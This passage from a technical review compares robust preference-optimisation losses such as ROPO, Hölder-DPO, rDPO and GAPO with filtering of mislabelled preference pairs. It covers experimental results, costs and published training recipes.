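Liang and colleagues also added the filter only after changing the loss, and never combined it with plain DPO. This order may understate the filter's value, since a filter usually helps less once the loss has already limited the damage. On the other hand, this filter uses ROPO's own losses to find suspect pairs, and DPO's losses separated flipped from unflipped labels much less well. The ablation cannot show whether a good outside filter could have replaced the new loss.

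They removed 20% of the pairs in the main tests and also tried 10% and 30%. Removing 20% or 30% worked better than 10%, and they recommend 20% because removing more risks losing too much good data. When 40% of labels are flipped, even a perfect filter that removes 20% of the pairs would leave half of the errors in any one round.

These figures come from the 2024 version. In the version published at ICML in 2025, Liang and colleagues added four "practical" noise settings alongside uniform flips, and reported that ROPO beat every baseline in all of them, by a margin that grew with the noise rate. The later abstract describes the loss as key to both noise tolerance and effective filtering, which fits the ablation better than the earlier claim about the filter.

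### Using a robust loss to build the filter

Hölder-DPO is another way to combine the two remedies, because training with it produces a list of suspect labels. Fujisawa and colleagues used it to train Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) on Anthropic's dialogue data, without adding any label flips. They then removed the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged, about a quarter of the data, and retrained with several losses.

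Every loss produced a better model when trained on the cleaned data, as judged by GPT-4. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO trained on all of it. Fujisawa and colleagues had expected this, since a simpler loss can learn more effectively once most of the wrong labels are gone. They recommend Hölder-DPO as a filter as well as a training loss.

This is direct evidence for filtering over a robust loss on real annotations, and it needed no outside judge. It also suggests that finding suspect labels and training on the rest are separate problems. Giving almost no weight to contradicted labels helps expose errors, but a model trained for use must also learn from difficult pairs and represent close preferences.

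The gain may again come more from removing bad pairs than from removing flipped labels. In many of the flagged pairs, both responses answered a harmful request. Yeh and Li found the same kind of pair in the same dataset, using reward models instead of a special loss.

They also compared losses without filtering, on multilingual conversations from OASST1 with 40% of the labels flipped.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
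|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

rDPO's failure to beat DPO here is surprising, since uniform flips at a high rate suit it best. The experimenters state that settings other than β and γ follow TRL's defaults. If that includes the flip rate, their rDPO was plain DPO under another name, which would explain why the two scores are so close.

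### Newer tests point in different directions

Luo and colleagues provide the strongest recent result in favour of a robust loss. RW-DPO trained on data with added label flips did slightly better than DPO trained on the same data without them. Finding and reversing every added flip before running DPO would therefore have worked slightly less well than leaving the flips in and using RW-DPO.

RW-DPO's win rate was no higher without added flips, so repairing the labels would not have helped it either. In PrefCleanBench, by contrast, filtering improved nearly every loss. The results may differ because the datasets contain different kinds of errors. Reversing a label at random leaves a good prompt and two usable responses, and a suitable loss can still learn from the many similar pairs. A real dataset also contains pairs that are not worth learning from under either label.

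In the tests of PerpCorrect, repairing labels did better even when the flips were random. But PerpCorrect had trusted labels to learn from and RW-DPO did not, so the results do not contradict each other.

Testing with random flips may also make robust losses look safer than they are. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) introduces GAPO, which reduces the weight of pairs whose margins are easily upset by a small change to the model. Its tests include flips chosen by response length, which teach the model that shorter is better. Once such flips reached 20%, Dr. DPO fell below plain DPO, while GAPO declined gradually and stayed ahead.

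A model easily learns a rule based on length, so the flipped labels soon have a low loss and Dr. DPO gives them more weight. A filter based on the model's own loss would similarly remove correct labels that favour a longer response, while an outside judge without a bias towards short answers would avoid this error.

Removing pairs during training can help without an estimate of the flip rate. A conference presentation of *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* reports that RAPPO, which drops the hardest pairs from the DPO loss, cut toxic responses from 6.3% with DPO to between 2.3% and 2.6%, depending on the version. The average reward rose from 1.55 to as much as 1.68. IPO and SimPO did about as well as DPO on reward and slightly worse on toxicity. The comparison includes no loss designed for wrong labels, such as rDPO or Dr. DPO, so it supports dropping pairs only over standard training.

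### Cost and published practice

Trying a robust loss takes much less money and computation than filtering. rDPO and cDPO need one extra number and almost no extra computation. Yeh and Li estimate that checking every label in the 160,800 Anthropic pairs with GPT-4o would cost about $350. Scoring the pairs with six reward models took under six hours on four H200 processors, and training and running eight models to measure reward gaps took under 16 hours. By comparison, a DPO training run took less than an hour and a half.

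Filtering can therefore cost several times as much as a training run of this size, but a developer pays for it once and can reuse the cleaned data for other models and losses. Robust losses avoid this cost, but finding a good flip rate takes several training runs, which can use up much of the saving.

Published advice on setting the flip rate is brief. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the rDPO formula and recommends a rate between 0.05 and 0.2, which it says covers most real annotation noise. The choice within that range matters, because using 0.2 when the true rate is 0.05 would make rDPO's margins grow without limit on clear-cut pairs.

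Published recipes also deal with errors before training starts. The Skywork-Reward-V2 recipe includes checking labels, and the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipes use pairs of responses from models of very different ability.

Some filters are much milder. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, starts with 5,733 pairs that the model generated itself and keeps about 95% to preserve variety and volume. One rule removes text to which the model assigns unusually low probability. Another ranks pairs by how strongly the reference model favours the preferred response and keeps the middle 95%. This drops the pairs where the reference model most strongly contradicts the label, which are the most likely to be mislabelled, and an equal number where it already agrees so strongly that training on them would add little.
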